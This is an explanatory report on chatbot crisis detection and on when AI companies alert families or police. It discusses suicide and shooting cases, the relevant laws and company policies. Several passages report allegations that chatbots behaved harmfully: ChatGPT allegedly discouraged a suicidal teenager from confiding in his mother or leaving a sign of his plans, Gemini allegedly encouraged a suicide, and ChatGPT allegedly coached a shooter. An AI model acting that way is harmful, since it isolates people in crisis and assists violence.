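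A human therapist who heard what Reiley's daughter told the chatbot might have encouraged inpatient treatment or had her committed, and Reiley suggests in her essay that her daughter may have held back from her therapist for fear of this. If so, she would probably have held back from a chatbot that could report her. But this is a guess about her motives. She may mainly have wanted to spare her parents, like the many people in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues who used AI to avoid burdening anyone. In that case, she might have minded a message to her therapist much less than one to her family.

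Reiley told NPR she believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people, and she argued in the essay that it helped Rottenberg hide the worst. If she is right, a warning about alerts might have made Rottenberg safer by putting her off ChatGPT, as long as she then spoke to someone else. But the same warning could have left her worse off if the conversations were the only relief she had. The 1,800 pages don't show whom she would have talked to without ChatGPT, so it's impossible to tell from them which would have happened.

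Reiley asked in her essay whether the chatbot should have reported the danger to someone who could have intervened. She also suggested the less intrusive step of requiring a suicidal user to complete a safety plan before the chatbot would continue. That would reveal nothing to anyone else, and neither would offering to help Rottenberg write to the therapist she was already seeing. Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched 15 months after Rottenberg's death, would have helped only if she had been willing to name someone.

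Reiley and her husband, Jonathan Rottenberg, decided not to sue. Reiley has instead told the story publicly and pressed AI companies to change.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who lived in California, died on 11 April 2025. In August, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a state court in San Francisco.

His parents' complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. It also alleges that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded his age. Yet his parents say that nothing ended the conversations or notified them.

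If these figures are right, the software had evidence of escalating risk from his account alone. A weekly count of flags would have shown the increase. Even a system that ignored every score below 90% would have had 23 occasions to act. But a flag is only a score, and nobody at OpenAI may have read the messages. That would fit Hill and Valentino-DeVries's report that the company's investigators were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm that spring.

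The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT told him it was wise, for the time being, not to open up to his mother. When he wrote of leaving a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to. If the quotations are accurate and in context, he wanted someone to know he was suicidal at that moment, so an alert might have been less of a betrayal than it would be for someone determined to keep the secret. A better reply would have encouraged him to go to his parents that night, which would have required no alert.

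OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and attributed the harm to his misuse of the product, since its terms prohibited minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and prohibited anyone from bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had reached out to people around him and they had ignored him. No court had ruled on either side's account when OpenAI filed this answer.

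The 100 suggestions and the 377 flags are consistent with each other. OpenAI cites the 100 suggestions as evidence that the safeguards worked, but they also imply that ChatGPT repeatedly recognised signs of trouble. The dispute is therefore largely about what the company should have done next, and whether ChatGPT's other replies undid the good advice.

OpenAI introduced its parental alerts a month after the Raines sued. Even if the alerts had existed earlier, Adam could have refused to link his account to a parent's, or opened another one. But the case for an alert is much stronger here than it was for Rottenberg. Adam was a minor, his parents say they would have acted, and by their count the system had months of warning.

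In a similar later case, the father of Jonathan Gavalas sued Google in March 2026 over his son's suicide, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged it. Lior notes the allegation that Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but that Google never restricted it. She suggests that courts might recognise a duty to protect users in such cases, and that even adults might need to name an emergency contact, since a company otherwise has no obvious person to tell.

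### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI suspended the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company's software had flagged her conversations, and staff had reviewed them. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) describes the conversations as being about gun violence. Lior recounts that staff discussed telling the authorities and decided against it. The company judged that the conversations did not meet its threshold for a referral, which was evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others.

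On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant and shot herself.

The software and the reviewers had both identified the right account, so the main allegation against OpenAI is that it set or applied its referral threshold wrongly. A more accurate classifier would not have changed the decision in June. Reading more of her conversations might have changed it, but only if they contained signs of more immediate danger.

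The threshold may have been wrong even if the staff applied it correctly. They were looking for immediate danger, and the attack came eight months later. If she had no definite plan in June, a rule that requires imminent danger would have ruled out a report, however disturbing the conversations were. Alternatively, the staff may have misjudged what they read. The remedy would be a lower threshold in the first case and better reviewers in the second, but only the conversations and the company's internal discussions could show which explanation is right. OpenAI has since changed its criteria for referral.

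When the government of British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September 2026, it asserted that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The RCMP is Canada's national police force, which also polices most small towns in the province. A call could have prevented the tragedy, but nobody can know whether it would have. Mother Jones (2026) reports that the local police already knew of other worrying behaviour by Van Rootselaar. A report about her chats might therefore have prompted them to act, or it might have been one more concern about someone they had already decided not to detain. In the *Tarasoff* case, the clinicians did call the police, who questioned Poddar and let him go.

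Suspending the account may even have made Van Rootselaar harder to watch. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that she got around the ban by opening a second account. A suspension denies dangerous users the chatbot's help only until they sign up again, and they learn from it that the company has noticed them. To keep banned users out, OpenAI would have to recognise them when they return, for instance by requiring identification or matching phones and payment cards, and every other user would lose some anonymity.

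The case became more serious for OpenAI in late September 2026, when media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, responded that Parliament would take up AI safety that autumn (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the criminal law to hold AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*).

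If the reports are accurate, OpenAI failed both by keeping quiet about a dangerous person and by providing a product that helped her. The dates of the chats also matter. If they took place before the suspension, the reviewers may have had stronger evidence than the company's decision implied. If they took place on the second account, OpenAI's systems may have failed to detect her the second time, and the case would concern detection as well as the threshold.

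By September, families of victims had filed seven federal lawsuits against OpenAI in California over the shooting. People who were students or staff at the school had filed 30 more, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). They want punitive damages, measures to prevent further attacks and all of OpenAI's internal documents on its decision not to inform the police. The province sued later that month. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports the province's further claim that OpenAI never delivered safety reforms it had promised after the attack.

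OpenAI has admitted that the chats were concerning enough to ban the account. In the motions that Weichel describes, it asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. It argued that the shooting also raises questions about local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. This argument is about where to hold the trial, not whether OpenAI should have called the police, though it indicates that the company would want a jury to consider what other institutions knew.

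Lior considers Tumbler Ridge a relatively straightforward case for a duty to protect, because OpenAI's software had flagged the conversations and people had read them. She warns that too broad a duty might encourage companies to stop monitoring so that they could say they never knew, though she expects courts to reject that excuse. Even so, a company's lawyers will notice that the plaintiffs' best evidence exists only because OpenAI monitored the conversations.

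### The Florida arrest

On 26 September 2026, five days after British Columbia sued OpenAI, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) reports that early the next morning she allegedly mentioned a new gun and a "last chance". Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and a human review team read them and reported them to the police. Deputies detained her at home without incident.

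This sequence comes from the arrest report. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not commented publicly on the case by early October. The company's privacy policy allows it to share personal data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property. Its policy on government requests is narrower, and makes an exception for emergencies involving imminent physical harm or death. A threat to shoot people, followed by a message about a new gun, could plausibly meet either standard. But Anthropic has not disclosed which standard its reviewers applied, or what else they saw in the conversation.

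Her own account has even less detail. The sheriff, Carmine Marceno, told a local television station that she said she used AI like a "diary". If that is accurate, she may have been venting with no thought of a reader, but people can also write real plans in a diary, so it does not show that she was harmless. Whether she had a new gun and whether she meant to use it matter more than what she called the chatbot, and we cannot determine either from an arrest report.

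Prosecutors charged her on 30 September under a Florida law against written threats to kill or injure someone or to carry out a mass shooting or act of terrorism. The offence is a second-degree felony, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant enters a plea, for 2 November.

According to TechSpot, the law behind the charge applies only if the writer makes the threat in a way that allows another person to view it. A paper diary locked in a drawer would probably not meet that condition, but prosecutors may argue that a message to Claude does because Anthropic's staff can read it. If they are right, the human review that is supposed to protect users from the software's mistakes would also help make their words a crime.

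Cheon and colleagues discuss this arrest and argue that even if a company is justified in telling the police, using the same conversation to punish the user needs its own justification. Preventing an attack required someone to find the woman, check whether she had a gun and judge whether she was dangerous. It did not obviously require a felony charge, though prosecutors would reply that threatening a police station is itself serious and that a charge may deter others. Someone who threatens armed deputies may also be in danger herself. Sending a mental-health crisis team with the deputies, or limiting how the authorities could use the messages afterwards, would have preserved most of the protection and made later users less afraid to write.

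A company alone could not guarantee such limits, because it loses control of the messages once the police have them. A milder response from Claude, such as asking whether she meant it, might have produced useful information with little downside. But it would have been a poor substitute for a referral if she really had a gun and a target.

Marceno concluded that users "need to understand that you are never truly anonymous". This is true of the service, but telling people with violent thoughts may lead some of them to confide in nobody.

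### Cases that never become public

People hear about a case when something goes wrong or the police arrest someone. Most other conversations leave no public trace, including those in which a chatbot company made the right decision.

| | Someone comes to serious harm | Nobody comes to serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| The company tells someone | Probably public, and people ask why the alert failed | Public if the police make an arrest, and otherwise known only to those involved |
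| The company tells nobody | Public if relatives, police or lawyers find the conversation | Nobody outside the company hears of it |

Rottenberg, Raine and Van Rootselaar belong in the lower left of the table. As far as anyone knows, the Florida woman belongs in the upper right. Even among the lower-left cases, which ones become known depends on chance. Reiley learned about "Harry" only because her daughter's friend asked to look at the laptop and her daughter had not deleted the conversations.

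The lower right is probably by far the largest group. Most people who tell ChatGPT about suicidal plans or intent do not die. Some will have written messages much like Rottenberg's and then recovered, perhaps because they could talk freely. These people have no reason to sue, and no journalist will find their transcripts.

For violent threats, whether a lower threshold makes sense depends largely on the size of this group. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI suspends 100 accounts a year for conversations as alarming as Van Rootselaar's, that one of the owners goes on to kill, and that a police visit would prevent one such attack in ten. Reporting all of them would mean about 1,000 needless reports for each attack prevented. Many people would accept that to save eight lives. If the company suspends 10,000 such accounts a year, the figure rises to about 100,000, which is much harder to defend,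 especially since some of the visits would end badly. OpenAI presumably knows roughly how many accounts it suspends for this reason. Cheon and colleagues cite work by Christakis, who found that companies largely do not disclose how many referrals they make or how often they are wrong. Some of these numbers could come out if the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits reach the exchange of documents.

Apparent successes are also hard to interpret. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a man who repeatedly entered detailed plans to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he was under arrest by mid-August. According to the entry, this plausibly prevented harm. That seems reasonable given the named victim and detailed plan, which also make a stronger case for referral than a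 general threat would. But the arrest shows only that the police took the report seriously. Judging whether it prevented harm would require knowing how many people with equally detailed plans never act on them, which the police cannot test.

These cases also don't show how many people alerts have helped or discouraged from speaking. A mother who gets a message in time may never tell anyone outside the family. Someone who reads about the Florida arrest and decides not to mention their own violent or suicidal thoughts leaves even less evidence, because there is no conversation to find. If that person later dies, their family may search the laptop, find nothing, and conclude that the person had nothing to confide.

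## What laws and company policies require and permit

No statute clearly required OpenAI to tell the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar, or Anthropic to report the woman in Florida. Most new chatbot laws require a company only to recognise that a user is in crisis and show them a helpline, so it can comply fully without telling anyone else. Other laws permit a company to tell someone outside the conversation, require it to report certain crimes, or restrict what it may share.

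| Rule | Status | Must the company look for a crisis? | Telling someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Yes, for suicide and self-harm | Not required |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | In effect yes, for suicide and self-harm | Not required |
| California's AB 1988 | A bill, in the state Senate in May 2026 | Yes, including harm to others | Optional, after human review |
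| Canada's Bill C-34 | A bill, in committee in December 2026 | In effect yes, including harm to others | Optional, but the company must publish any policy on it |
| US Stored Communications Act | In force, but may not cover chatbots | No | Permitted in an emergency |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | In force | No, and it restricts looking | Permitted in narrow circumstances |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force, but may not cover chatbots | No general duty | Required for suspected crimes that threaten life |

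### State laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts customer service bots, video game characters and some other products. *AB 1988* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), an analysis of a later bill, notes that ChatGPT and Gemini can meet this definition even though they are general-purpose chatbots. But the committee reads SB 243 as covering only platforms that offer several chatbots, so the maker of a single general-purpose chatbot might argue that it is exempt.

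SB 243 requires companies it covers to have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. Companies must also publish details of the protocol. Users injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law doesn't explicitly require a classifier, but companies need some way to detect suicidal thoughts in order to make the required referrals.

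Detecting a crisis and showing the user a hotline number adds little to what the company already knows about the user. The company could score each message for signs of crisis, show the number if needed and discard the score. But the threat of lawsuits gives it a reason to keep the score, because a stored record would help it prove that it had shown the number.

From July 2027, companies must also send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that doesn't identify anyone and includes how many times they referred users to a crisis service. These may become the first regular public figures of this kind, but a count of referrals doesn't show how many were mistaken or whether anyone called.

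New York's law addresses detection more directly than California's, requiring reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and a notice that refers the user to a crisis service. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship, which is narrower than California's test, which depends on what a chatbot can do. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

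AB 1988 would go much further than either law. Under the version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in April 2026, a company would have to monitor conversations for credible signs that a user intends or wants to harm themselves or others, considering context and not just keywords. After one such sign, the chatbot would show a supportive warning and contact details for the 988 crisis line. If another appeared within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop replying until an employee or agent had read the messages in context and decided what to do. That person could restore the chat, close the account, or notify "appropriate contacts or authorities". CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026) shows that the bill had reached the state Senate by 21 May.

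The 72-hour rule would require companies to keep a flag briefly after a conversation ends. The pause would be hardest on people in the most danger, who would be unable to continue the conversation while they waited for a moderator.

Users who learned the rule could avoid the pause by not mentioning suicide again. A novelist who spent a weekend writing a suicide scene might be locked out until a stranger read the draft. The bill would at least bar the company from calling the pause a punishment or telling users how risky it considers them.

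### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that on 5 December a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and would consider amendments in the new year. Much of the debate has been about an age limit for social media and the definition of hate speech. The government has a majority, so the bill's chatbot clauses will probably survive if ministers want them.

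According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), these clauses would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to harm themselves or seriously injure or kill someone else. The chatbot would then have to direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment. Canada has had a 24-hour crisis line, 988, since 2023, so companies could meet this requirement fairly easily for suicide. It is less obvious which service would suit someone who says they want to shoot their classmates.

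Interrupting the conversation may also be the wrong response for many users. Suicidal thoughts can be passive, and in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, more people ranked an immediate connection to a human last than first. The effect on users will depend largely on whether "interrupt" means showing a message or ending the chat.

Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act would require each company to publish a digital safety plan that includes any criteria and procedures it has for reporting a risk of serious violence to the RCMP. Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots* describes this as openness about reporting thresholds. Users would gain information that no large company now gives them in full. But the bill would not require companies to call the police, and a company with no reporting policy could apparently comply by saying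 so.

Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a group campaigning against Bill C-34, argues in the Epoch Times that companies would have to monitor everything to find the conversations they must interrupt. Because penalties can reach 3% of global revenue, he expects companies to report too many people to the police. However, *Bill C-34 at a glance*, a summary by the law firm Osler, says the bill does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content.

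Both can be right about monitoring. "Harmful content" in the bill means seven listed categories, such as incitement to violence, and a user's own despair is not one of them. A chatbot would still have to recognise that despair to interrupt. But the model processes every message anyway, so the duty does not by itself require a lasting record or a human reader. Neilson also suggests that the police might count as a crisis service. That seems a stretch, because the clause directs the user to the service and does not require the company to send the chat there.

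The worry about over-reporting is stronger, though more because of lawsuits than fines. DLA Piper warns that published safety plans could help claimants bring class actions. A company that published a precise threshold and then failed to report someone who met it would be easy to sue. It could protect itself by reporting more people or by keeping its published policy vague.

Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search among the constitutional rights the bill engages. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy objects to simply requiring companies to monitor and report private conversations, and would rather regulate how companies design chatbots. Many details are still missing, including which chatbots the law would cover. In The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded a Canadian AI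 safety group, says the bill's effectiveness depends on how the government works out these details. DLA Piper expects this could take years even if the bill passes quickly.

### The American emergency exception

The Stored Communications Act (1986) limits when email providers and similar companies may disclose the contents of people's communications. An exception lets a provider disclose them to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The provider may share only communications that relate to the emergency, and the exception does not require it to share any.

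Cheon and colleagues use this exception as a benchmark for chatbots but leave open whether the Act covers chatbots. It might not, because Congress wrote it for companies that carry or store messages between other people. A Claude user writes to Anthropic's own system, so Anthropic might count as the intended recipient, who is free to disclose a message. The Act also protects data that a company stores or processes for a customer, but only if the company is not allowed to access the contents for other purposes. Many AI companies reserve the right to use conversations for training or safety.

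If the Act does not cover chatbots, users have less protection, because companies could report them to the police without an emergency. Companies would be bound mainly by their own promises and other privacy laws. If the Act does cover chatbots, it could have made reporting Van Rootselaar legally harder. OpenAI judged in June 2025 that she posed no immediate danger, so it would be hard to argue that there was an emergency. The Act's definition of a government body also includes only American ones, so OpenAI might have had to go through the FBI to reach the RCMP, unless another exception applied.

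The emergency exception does not cover disclosures to relatives either. If the Act applies, a company would normally need consent to tell a user's sister what the user had written. Trusted Contact obtains that consent in advance, so it is legally safer than an unexpected call to the family.

The clearest American duty to report covers apparent child sexual abuse material, not signs of a crisis. Online services must report this material once they know about it, however old it is, but even this law does not require them to search for it.

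State privacy laws can restrict sharing further. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers by algorithm, which could include a suicide-risk score. Utah limits how companies may sell or share what users tell their mental-health chatbots. A company with users in every state may therefore have to detect suicidal thoughts under one law and handle the result as protected health data under another.

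### European rules on health data and vital interests

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as especially sensitive, so a company that uses it needs a general legal basis and must also meet one of a short list of exceptions. A suicide-risk score very probably counts as health data, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact gets the same protection.

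Explicit consent is the simplest exception. A company could ask users to agree to crisis detection when they sign up, but they must consent freely and be able to withdraw their consent. Another exception lets a company use health data to protect someone's vital interests, essentially their life, if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. This would cover someone who loses consciousness during a chat. It would not obviously cover an adult who understands the danger and refuses help, a distinction close to the one Samaritans makes.

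Vital interests are also a poor justification for scanning everyone. In a 2023 case about how Meta combined users' data, the Court of Justice held that a commercial social network could not justify processing data as a purely abstract and preventive way of protecting lives. The case did not concern suicide detection, and a court might be more willing to accept a system built for that purpose. But the ruling helps explain why a company might limit detection in Europe, as Facebook did.

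National laws can fill some of the gap. Britain, which kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, lets organisations use sensitive data without consent to protect children and some adults at risk, if asking for consent would be impractical or would undermine the protection. These adults must have care needs that leave them unable to protect themselves, so many suicidal adults would not qualify.

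EU law comes much closer than C-34 to imposing a duty to report threats to others. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting service must promptly tell the authorities if it becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. A hosting service stores information at a user's request, and it is unclear whether a chatbot counts as one. Suicide is not a crime in EU countries, so the duty would not cover a user who threatens only themselves. The Act also forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor, so a company does not have to look for signs of such crimes.

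### How OpenAI's policy changed

Companies decide who is told about a conversation when the law leaves them a choice. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it might refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement" because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government in a letter of February 2026 that it had already made its criteria more flexible. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published that April, sets out the procedure:

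1. Automated systems flag an account or conversation.
2. Trained staff read the messages, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time.
3. If they find signs of serious real-world harm, the case goes to a deeper investigation that rates the risk using structured criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
4. If there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

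The notice is worded more firmly than in 2025, when OpenAI said only that it "may" refer such cases. It also allows for users who do not explicitly discuss the target, means or timing of an attack, which is sensible because few people planning a shooting will tell a chatbot all three. But reviewers must then infer that violence is imminent without being told when it will happen, so they rely less on recognising a stated plan and more on predicting behaviour. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the new criteria would have changed the decision about Van Rootselaar.

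OpenAI also says in the notice that it bans a dangerous user's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal against a ban, but the notice mentions no appeal against a referral. A user who never learns of a referral could not appeal against it.

OpenAI's statement on self-harm offers limited reassurance because the word "currently" leaves room for change, and the April notice neither repeats nor withdraws the statement. The statement also predates Altman's policy of contacting the authorities about some suicidal teenagers. Adults may still have the protection that OpenAI described in 2025, but teenagers do not fully have it.

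### Eight conditions for telling the police

Cheon and colleagues asked when a company is justified in reporting a private conversation to the state without being asked. Using contextual integrity, they compared chatbots with confidential counselling, public posts and private messages. Most of their conditions for reporting come from three American rules that allow disclosure to prevent harm: the HIPAA exception for serious threats, the Stored Communications Act's emergency exception, and California's rules for psychotherapists.

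| Criterion | What it asks | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Is there a risk of serious harm to life or physical safety? | Required |
| Imminence | Is the harm about to occur? | Presumptive |
| Identifiable target | Is it apparent which person, place or group is at risk? | Presumptive |
| Judgement | Does the decision rest on facts in the conversation, does a person review it, and has the company published the deciding factors? | Required |
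| Appropriate recipient | Do the police hear only about risks to others? | Recommended |
| Minimal information | Does the company disclose what types of information it shares, and share only what is necessary? | Required |
| Later use | Does the state separately control use of the conversation to punish its author? | Recommended, for the state |
| Notice | Does the company publish its criteria and procedure in advance? | Required |
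| | Does it tell the user once the danger has passed? | Recommended |

A referral must meet every required condition to be justified. It may miss a presumptive condition only under a narrow exception that the company has published beforehand. Meeting a recommended condition protects the user better, but a referral can be justified without it.

The exception is meant for cases such as someone who writes that they have bought a gun for an attack but have not chosen a date or place. A company could report this person if a human reviewer confirmed that they intended to attack and had a realistic chance of carrying it out. It should not report someone who writes in anger that they want to kill people but gives no sign of a target, means or preparation.

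Even where the three American rules agree, Cheon and colleagues had to decide how strong to make each condition. All three rules require something like imminence, but Cheon and colleagues make it only presumptive, because a strict requirement would miss attacks still being prepared. None of the rules requires a human reviewer, but Cheon and colleagues do, because software makes mistakes and an arrest is hard to reverse. These choices are reasonable, but another group could start from the same laws and reach a different list.

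The criteria might not have led to a report about Van Rootselaar, because the exception would not have applied if her conversations revealed violent interests but no preparation. Cheon and colleagues accept that requiring a threat to be imminent has drawbacks, and would handle such cases with warnings, account restrictions and information about counselling. Those measures avoid reporting the many users who never act, but suspending her account did not stop Van Rootselaar.

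### What six companies tell their users

Cheon and colleagues then compared their criteria with 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, collected in October 2026. Three of the researchers independently judged each company on eight items, for a total of 48 judgements. The table summarises some of their findings.

| Company | Grounds for sharing a conversation | Who decides | Does it rule out reporting self-harm to the police? |
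|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety notice: imminent and credible harm to others. Privacy policy: also rights, property and violations of its terms | Trained staff | Yes, as of August 2025 |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to a person or to property. Its terms also allow reports at its "sole discretion" | Not stated | No |
| Microsoft | Emergencies, but also crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | Not stated | No |
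| Meta | Emergencies, but also fraud, suspicious activity and protection of property | Not stated | No |
| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | Not stated | No |
| xAI | Protection of rights, property or personal safety | Not stated | No |

A company's safety notice can be much narrower than its privacy policy. OpenAI's April notice suggests that the company reports planned violence, but its privacy policy, updated in September, also allows it to share data with governments for other purposes, including protecting its property. OpenAI doesn't specify in either document which one prevails. It could fix this by adding a sentence to the privacy policy stating that any reports of conversations it makes without a request follow the safety notice.

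None of the six companies requires an identifiable target for a report or discloses which facts would trigger one. OpenAI refers to "structured criteria" but does not publish them. Companies may worry that dangerous users would learn from published criteria what to leave out, but Cheon and colleagues argue that a company can name the relevant facts, such as a target, a weapon or a date, without revealing how its software finds them. OpenAI and Meta already describe their alerts to relatives in more detail than most companies describe their reports to the police.

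None of the six companies promises to tell users that it has reported them. Five say they generally notify users when a government asks for their data, and Google and Meta give delayed notice after some emergencies. A user may therefore be more likely to learn about a police request than about a report the company chose to make.

All three evaluators agreed on 41 of the 48 judgements (85%), and the majority decided the rest. They agreed for every company on imminence, target, who decides, recipient and later notification, but for only three of the six on how much information gets shared. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because all three are authors and worked from the same guidelines, and on some items no company's documents gave any information.

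OpenAI's favourable result also depends on how one reads its documents. The evaluators first treated the broad clauses as the real limits on what a company might report, and on that reading no company restricted its reports to serious physical harm. They then decided that a specific safety notice should take priority and judged seven items again. On this second reading, only OpenAI restricted its reports in this way. Cheon and colleagues disclose the change, and their findings on undisclosed facts and later notification hold on either reading.

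The paper lists other limits too. Public documents may not match what staff do, and policies change often. The law enforcement documents from Google, Microsoft and Meta apply to each company as a whole, not specifically to its chatbot. The study covered only American companies and American law, and it left out Grok on the social network X. It therefore shows how little users can find out, but not whether the companies report too many people or too few.

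### A narrow duty to protect or warn

Lior proposes that courts recognise a limited duty like the one *Tarasoff* imposed on therapists. It would apply most clearly when a company's staff had already read a flagged conversation, as happened with Van Rootselaar. Depending on the case, the company might have to restrict the account, contact a designated person or alert the authorities. Courts would ask whether the company had acted reasonably given what it knew, so they could avoid the harder question of whether a chatbot is a defective product.

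Lior acknowledges that even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and that content moderators have less expertise. Violent talk is also common online, so there would probably be many false alarms. She also notes that the clinicians in Tarasoff knew whom Poddar had threatened, whereas a chatbot company may have no identifiable victim to protect.

The duty would also punish missed reports much more than needless ones. A murder victim's family can sue over a failure to report, but someone who gets a needless police visit will usually have a weaker claim. Suppose a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a needless visit, so that the company should report when the probability of an attack is above 1%. If the company pays for all the harm from a missed attack but only a tenth of the harm from a needless visit, it has an incentive to report above about 0.1%. Limiting the duty to explicit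 threats against identifiable victims, and protecting companies that meet it, would reduce the pressure to over-report but would miss people who never name a target.

A broader duty to report could even harm prosecutions. If American law required companies to search all conversations and report what they found, courts might treat them as agents of the government. Defendants could then argue that the searches violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. Lior mentions this risk, and it is a good reason to limit any reporting duty to what a company already knows.

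### A legal privilege for conversations with AI

The protection Altman wants for conversations with AI could be a legal privilege, which would let users keep those conversations out of court. At present, courts can demand them and can override a user's decision to delete them. In May 2025, a federal court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted.

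Broad data-sharing clauses in privacy policies make it harder for users to claim an existing privilege. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant's exchanges with Claude about his legal situation were not privileged. One reason was that Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to disclose users' data to the authorities.

A legal privilege for chatbot conversations would protect people in crisis less than many of them might expect. It governs evidence in legal proceedings, so it would not stop a company from scanning messages, having staff read them or alerting a parent. It would do almost nothing for someone who fears a police visit. It would mainly help people whose conversations might later be sought as evidence, such as a mother in a custody dispute who had told a chatbot about her depression.

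It would also be difficult to define which conversations a privilege should cover. Therapy involves a licensed professional and an appointment, while a chat with an AI can move from a tax return to suicide and back. A privilege for every conversation would protect a fraudster's plans as well as a patient's confession, and one limited to emotional support would leave users unsure which messages it covered.

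A legal privilege for conversations with chatbots could keep evidence of what chatbots do out of court. The Raines' lawsuit relies on their son's conversations with a chatbot. Relatives who represent a dead user's estate can often waive privilege, so the Raines might still have been able to use his. The families of Van Rootselaar's victims would have no such power over her chats. Lawmakers could partly solve this by letting the user, but not the company, claim the privilege, and by making an exception for lawsuits about the chatbot's own conduct.

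### Separate recipients for self-harm and threats to others

Cheon and colleagues recommend that companies contact the police only about risks to others, and direct people at risk of self-harm to crisis support or emergency medical help. Suicide is not a crime in most places, and the studies of concealment suggest that some people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear forced intervention. The proposal is easy to adopt because it requires no new law. OpenAI had a similar policy for adults in 2025.

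A promise not to report suicidal users to the police is hard to carry out in practice, because a company that keeps it can still bring an officer to the user's door by calling an ambulance. It would be more honest to tell users who is likely to respond in their area, and to use mobile crisis teams without police where such teams exist.

Some people threaten both themselves and others. If someone writes that he will kill his family and then himself, Cheon and colleagues would report the threat against his family and refer his suicide risk to crisis support. This could limit what the company shares, but officers going to the house need to know that he may want to die, because it affects how they should approach him. The safety of everyone in the house should outweigh keeping the two risks strictly separate.

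### Court review before punishment

The Florida woman's messages were first used to prevent a possible attack and then became the basis of a felony charge. Cheon and colleagues propose requiring a judge to approve this second use. The judge could check whether the original report was justified and whether the person had done anything beyond writing, such as buying a weapon. Prosecutors could still use the conversation as evidence of other crimes under the ordinary rules.

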